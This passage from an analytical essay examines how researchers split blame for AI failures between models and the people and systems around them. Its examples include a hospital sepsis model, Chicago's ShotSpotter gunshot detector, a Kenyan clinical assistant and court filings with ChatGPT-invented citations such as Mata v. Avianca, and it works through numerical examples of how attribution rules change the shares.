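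Factors outside the model also contributed. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had developed the model with records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, while the Michigan patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019. Hospitals could have checked the model on their own patients before relying on it. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures also reflects different tests. The Michigan team used another definition of sepsis and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. Those alerts could make a model look accurate without helping anybody.

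Adapting a tool to a new place has become easier since then. Penda adapted GPT-4o for Kenya without retraining it, by adding local guidelines and information about common diseases to the model's standing instructions and telling it which tests Penda's clinics could offer. Some clinicians still asked for closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines.

The choice of site still limits what any of these studies can establish. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and it reports that an earlier set of automated reminders had raised adherence to guidelines from 40 per cent, the national level, to over 90 per cent. This could lead the study to understate the benefits of AI Consult, because the clinicians had less room to improve. It could also overstate them, because Penda had the engineers, managers and data to notice that alerts were failing and fix them. A rural clinic with poor internet access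 might make more errors but be less able to prevent them.

### Correct alerts that take up time

A tool can also cause harm by taking people away from other work. In Korom's study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. Longer visits may be worthwhile if they prevent errors, but they make other patients wait when the clinic is full. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so it is uncertain whether AI Consult lengthens visits at Penda's clinics. More evidence of this kind of harm comes from Chicago's police.

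Chicago installed the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Microphones on buildings and lamp posts picked up loud noises, and software identified possible gunshots and calculated where they came from. A company employee checked each recording before police received an alert. Dispatchers gave the alerts the same priority as emergency calls about an immediate threat to life.

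Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, found that officers responded to about 70 alerts a day and spent 20 minutes on each. With an average of 3.35 officers at each scene, this took about 75 hours of police time a day. Dispatchers took about a minute (23 per cent) longer to find a free officer for urgent emergency calls, and officers arrived about two minutes (13 per cent) later. The probability that a call led to an arrest fell by 9 per cent. The version published in 2026 gives almost the same figures for calls unrelated to gunfire.

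The delays could have occurred even if every alert had been for a real gunshot, because officers investigating the alerts would still have been unavailable to somebody reporting a burglary. Hoffmann's category of integration harm covers such cases. A more sensitive detector could even have lengthened the delays by picking up more gunshots for officers to investigate. Some of the alerts were probably false, and better software could have prevented those trips, but Topper and Ferrazares could not determine how many alerts were false.

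The city started with the 12 districts that had the most gun violence, where response times might have worsened anyway. Topper and Ferrazares therefore compared the change in response times in each district after it received the detector with the change over the same period in districts that did not yet have it. This works only if response times in both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Police also opened new data centres in many districts at about the same time, which could have affected the results.

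The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which suggests that the detector caused them by keeping officers too busy. The increase in the time before dispatch is the more reliable of the two estimates, because the data included that time for every call, while about 45 per cent of the arrival times were missing.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against any benefit to people who are shot. According to a National Institute of Justice summary, ShotSpotter led to faster police responses to gunfire, but Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims or gun-related arrests in Chicago.

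Chicago switched the detector off in September 2024, which made it possible to measure the effect of removing it. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that responses to urgent calls became an average of 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors. This is about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the detector, so something else had probably improved too. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis had no peer review or published method and ignored seasonal changes in crime. The company has an interest in the result, but its point about seasons is reasonable. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026), the city council was still arguing about the analysis and the city had not replaced the detector.

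Chicago also settled a class action over how officers used the alerts. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the August 2025 agreement, under which an alert alone does not justify stopping or searching anyone. The rule protects people near the scene of an alert, but it would not have freed officers to answer other calls.

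## Why different methods give different shares

The studies described so far place anything from almost none to all of the failures outside the model. Much of this spread would remain even if every AI system failed in the same way, because researchers count different units, miss different errors and follow different rules for naming a cause. The table compares the main results, and several of its shares are calculations from the published counts.

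| Source | Unit counted | Attribution rule | Share placed outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padua laboratory | Wrong results that ward staff had doubted | Phase in which the error arose | 87% in 1996, 85% in 2006 |
| Utrecht laboratory | Staff incident reports | Most prominent cause | 85% of reports, 68% of severe cases |
| Macquarie device study | Safety reports to the FDA | Root cause or most significant factor | 89%, or 54% without the events in which the device captured no data |
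| Hoffmann | Incidents in the news | Every mechanism that contributed | 55.5% had no AI failure |
| Microsoft's service records | Serious service incidents | Cause mentioned first in the summary | 100% (narrow boundary), 0–4% (wide boundary) |
| British chatbot experiment | Answers that named no relevant illness | Step at which the illness was lost | 52–92%, depending on who is to blame for incomplete conversations |
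| Kenyan clinics | Risky plans left in the final notes | Comparison of notes before and after the advice | About 84% |

The largest difference depends on whether the serving software behind most of Microsoft's incidents counts as part of the model. Using the same definition of the model throughout would still not make the other figures comparable.

### Harm that either side could have prevented

Suppose that a model makes an error with probability *e* and that people catch a share *c* of its errors. Suppose also that people spoil a correct output with probability *u*, for example by sending it to the wrong ward. Harm occurs when nobody catches an error or when somebody spoils a correct output, so its probability is:

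*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*u*

If *e* is 0.05, *c* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.01, the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 uses. People catch 400 of them, and the other 100 do harm. People also spoil 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs, for a total of 195 harmful events.

A perfect model would eliminate the 100 uncaught errors. It would also produce 500 more correct outputs, of which people would spoil five, so harmful events would fall from 195 to 100, or by 49 per cent. Perfect surroundings, in which people caught every error and spoiled nothing, would prevent all 195. The two preventable shares add up to 149 per cent. They overlap because each of the 100 uncaught errors required both a mistake by the model and a failure to catch it.

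A coder who attributes each event to its earliest fault would place 95 of the 195 events (49 per cent) outside the model. One who attributes each event to the last missed chance to prevent harm would place all 195 outside, because in every case somebody missed an error or made one. A coder who records every contributing cause would find causes outside the model in 100 per cent of the events and the model involved in 51 per cent. All three would be describing the events correctly. A rule such as "most prominent cause" leaves the coder to judge which of these answers to give.

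Expecting the people and systems around a model to work perfectly is also a demanding standard. To catch every error in a difficult diagnosis, a hospital would need someone who could make the diagnosis without the model. It is fairer to compare the effects of halving each kind of failure, one at a time.

| Change | Harmful events in 10,000 uses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | – |
| The model makes half as many errors | 147.5 | 24% |
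| People miss half as many of its errors | 145 | 26% |
| People spoil half as many correct outputs | 147.5 | 24% |
| People miss half as many errors and spoil half as many correct outputs | 97.5 | 50% |

With these numbers, each of the three improvements, made alone, would help almost equally, so the cheapest would be the best place to start. Readers could not learn this from a study that reported only "100 per cent outside the model".

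The result also depends on which deployments the researchers study. If nobody checked the outputs, there would be 595 harmful events, and a perfect model would prevent 83 per cent of them. If people still caught 80 per cent of errors but the model erred in only 1 per cent of uses, a perfect model would prevent 16 per cent of the remaining harm. The same model can therefore account for most of the preventable harm in a clinic that doesn't check outputs and less than half in one that does.

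The formula treats the model's error rate and people's vigilance as independent, which they may not be. If the error rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent and people still caught 80 per cent of errors, harm would fall by 39 per cent. But if people came to trust the better model and caught only 40 per cent, harm would fall by 18 per cent. An investigator might then blame the extra harm on careless staff, although they had become careless because the model was usually right.

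### Errors that nobody notices

So far we have assumed that researchers know about every event. Suppose a system has produced 20 model errors and 40 other errors, so 67 per cent arose outside the model. If people notice 20 per cent of the model errors and 80 per cent of the others, they will record 4 and 32, and the recorded outside share will be 89 per cent. If the detection rates were reversed, they would record 16 and 8, and the recorded outside share would be 33 per cent.

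The distortion in the recorded shares depends only on the ratio of the two detection rates. In the first case, people were four times as likely to notice the other errors, so a true ratio of two to one was recorded as eight to one. The Padua study of 2006 recorded 136 errors outside the analysis and 24 within it, a ratio of 5.7 to 1. If ward staff were four times as likely to notice errors outside the analysis, the true ratio would be about 1.4 to 1, and the outside share would fall from 85 to 59 per cent. But the ward staff also overlooked many of their own errors, and nobody has measured either detection rate, so the true outside share could instead be higher than 85 per cent.

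Definitions also affect which errors people record. The 2002 review that Plebani co-wrote found no shared definition of a laboratory error, and noted that researchers used "blunder", "mistake", "problem" and "defect" as well. A study of defects presumably includes minor faults that a study of blunders leaves out.

Researchers don't have to rely on complaints if they can check every output. Invented references are one of the few AI errors that they can check for this thoroughly on a large scale, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references from 2025. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of such errors.

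Courts are more likely than scientific reviewers to discover invented citations, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up the cases in a filing. Reviewers seldom have as much to gain from checking a bibliography. If researchers counted only the invented citations that someone had complained about, they might conclude that language models were less reliable for lawyers than for scientists, even if the only difference was in who checked the citations.

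### Mata v. Avianca

Court filings with invented cases are a good test of attribution rules because the facts are usually simple. The model invents a case, and the person who files the document does not check it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, which contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

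In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, his lawyers used ChatGPT because their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

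Either a model that cited only real cases or a lawyer who looked the cases up would have prevented this incident, so the preventable share is 100 per cent for each. People who classified the incident still reached different answers.

| Source | What it records | Where this places the fault |
|---|---|---|
| MIT taxonomy, in the AI Incident Database | Main cause "AI", unintentional, after deployment | The AI |
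| Bajaj | Nobody verified the citations before filing them | The system around the model |
| Charlotin | A lawyer used ChatGPT, with a list of the false material | Neither |
| Judge Castel's order | The lawyers abandoned their responsibilities | The lawyers |

Software, not a human coder, assigned the MIT label. The same entry, *Incident 541* in the AI Incident Database, lists the two lawyers both as deployers of the AI and, with their client, among the people it harmed. The headlines of the 58 news reports it links to are just as divided. In one, ChatGPT causes "legal chaos", while another includes the phrase "stop blaming ChatGPT". Hoffmann's method could record both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight.

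Bajaj argues that language models are well known to invent citations, so the system should have included a check, and that "the model behaved as models do". This is sensible advice for a law firm, which can add a check but cannot retrain ChatGPT. As a rule for finding causes, however, it would attribute failures from almost any well-known model weakness to something outside the model. For example, if a bleed detector known to miss thin bleeds missed one, that would count as a failure of the surrounding system, not the detector.

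Even a single record can support more than one account of a failure's cause. In 2025, lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority cited a non-existent case that ChatGPT had invented. The explanation in the OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) mentions both the invented case and the firm's failure to verify it, calls the event misuse, and labels it an AI incident with indirect harm. That label is correct under the OECD's definition, but a researcher who wanted a single cause could use the record to support either the model's error or the firm's failure to check it.

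According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. A percentage from any one taxonomy therefore depends on the question its designers wanted to answer.

### Counting events or counting harm

Mata's case is one entry in Charlotin's database, but that entry lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The 2,334 court cases could count as thousands of separate failures by users to check a document and one known weakness of language models. Users would then account for nearly all the failures. But failing to check could equally count as one recurring human weakness, leaving one failure for users and one for the models.

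Weighting events by harm also changes the shares. In the Utrecht laboratory, the analytical share was 13.5 per cent of all reports but 32 per cent of the severe cases. For court filings, the obvious measure of harm is money. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the amounts in Charlotin's database. Among entries for American lawyers that included a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. A simple count gives a case at the median the same weight as the largest one, although the amount in the largest was almost 37 times as high.

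These penalties poorly measure the damage from invented citations, because judges also punish what lawyers do afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. Weighting failures by penalty would therefore exaggerate the human share, because a lawyer's dishonesty can raise the penalty for the same false citation.

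The client's loss would be a better measure, but it is harder to find. In a 2023 Maine case in the same database, a court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer, who had cited two fabricated cases, and ordered that person to pay legal fees and costs. Losing the claim may have mattered more than the payment. Weighting the case by harm would require knowing whether the claim would have succeeded with real citations.

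### Who gains from which answer

The people who name the cause of an incident often have a stake in the answer. A manufacturer that can blame user error may avoid a recall, a lawsuit or lost sales, as with the heart monitor that five people used during heart attacks. A hospital or law firm that can blame AI error looks like the victim of a bad product rather than a careless user of it. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, told the court he had been unaware that ChatGPT's "content could be false".

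In the example with 195 harmful events, a manufacturer who always blamed the last missed check could truthfully report that all of them involved a failure outside the model. A hospital that always blamed the earliest fault could just as truthfully report 49 per cent. Both rules are defensible, but choosing one over the other can change the share by about 51 percentage points, more than most of the differences between the studies in the first table.

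Courts and tribunals do not always let organisations blame their software. Bajaj describes how an Air Canada chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. People also shift blame to other people. Vaquill AI reports that a Colorado lawyer who had found fabricated citations in his own filing did not alert the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day, most of which the court put on hold.

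Researchers can also have a stake in the answer. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, so he might benefit if people thought invented citations were a serious threat. But he told Robert that they were not a major problem, which makes that judgement more credible.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the idea to accidents with complex automated systems. Drawing on several well-known cases and their press coverage, Elish argues that people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an action when that person had only limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, notes that a moral crumple zone, unlike a car's, protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

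The school principal in the Kenwood case fits this description fairly well. She passed the alert to the police, but she had no authority to validate or cancel it. An account that stopped at "the principal did not read the cancellation" would be accurate but would leave out the alert's design, the long list of recipients and the software's mistake.

An operator can also have full formal authority but much less in practice. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker emphasises that the score should only inform decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can read its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with a legitimate need have had difficulty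 getting their medication. When a doctor follows a wrong score, the doctor still signs the decision, even though overruling the score could have put their career at risk.

The objection to this view is that operators have duties, and a machine's mistake does not cancel them. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about a lawyer using a reliable AI tool, just as lawyers use junior colleagues and legal databases, but that existing court rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" to ensure their filings are accurate. A few weeks earlier, Judge Brantley Starr had made this duty more explicit by requiring lawyers to certify that their filings were either free of AI text or thoroughly checked by a human, according to OECD's *Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident* (2023).

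The duty is reasonable because a lawyer usually has enough time and training to check that a case exists. It is also hard to argue that lawyers can't foresee the risk, since UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent even in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Elish's argument concerns people with limited control, so it doesn't excuse Mata's lawyers, who could have stopped the filing at any time. It applies much better to a driver whose car hands back control less than a second before a crash.

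People without a lawyer fall somewhere in between. By Vaquill AI's count, they made up 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026. They can look up a case just as a lawyer can, and Hicks describes free tools for doing so, but many have never read a court decision and may not realise that a chatbot can invent one. Holding them to the rules may be necessary to protect the other side, but it does not show that they had as much control over the outcome as a professional would.

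Responsibility and cause are different questions. Judge Castel could hold the lawyers fully responsible without denying that ChatGPT had invented the cases, because he was deciding who had broken a rule. Reducing the number of such filings requires knowing which change would work, and relying on lawyers' clear duty to check may not be the most effective approach. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, after the fine in Mata's case had made news around the world. By 10 October 2026 there were another 361. Lawyers were also using AI more, so the penalties may have prevented some cases, but they clearly did not make every lawyer check.

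The numbers have recently begun to fall. Robert reports that the database, which covers all countries and kinds of litigant, had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The last figure is incomplete and will probably rise as Charlotin adds older decisions. He largely credits better models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, developers have done more to reduce these failures than judges have, even though the judges blamed the people who filed the documents. His explanation is difficult to test with the database because 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool.
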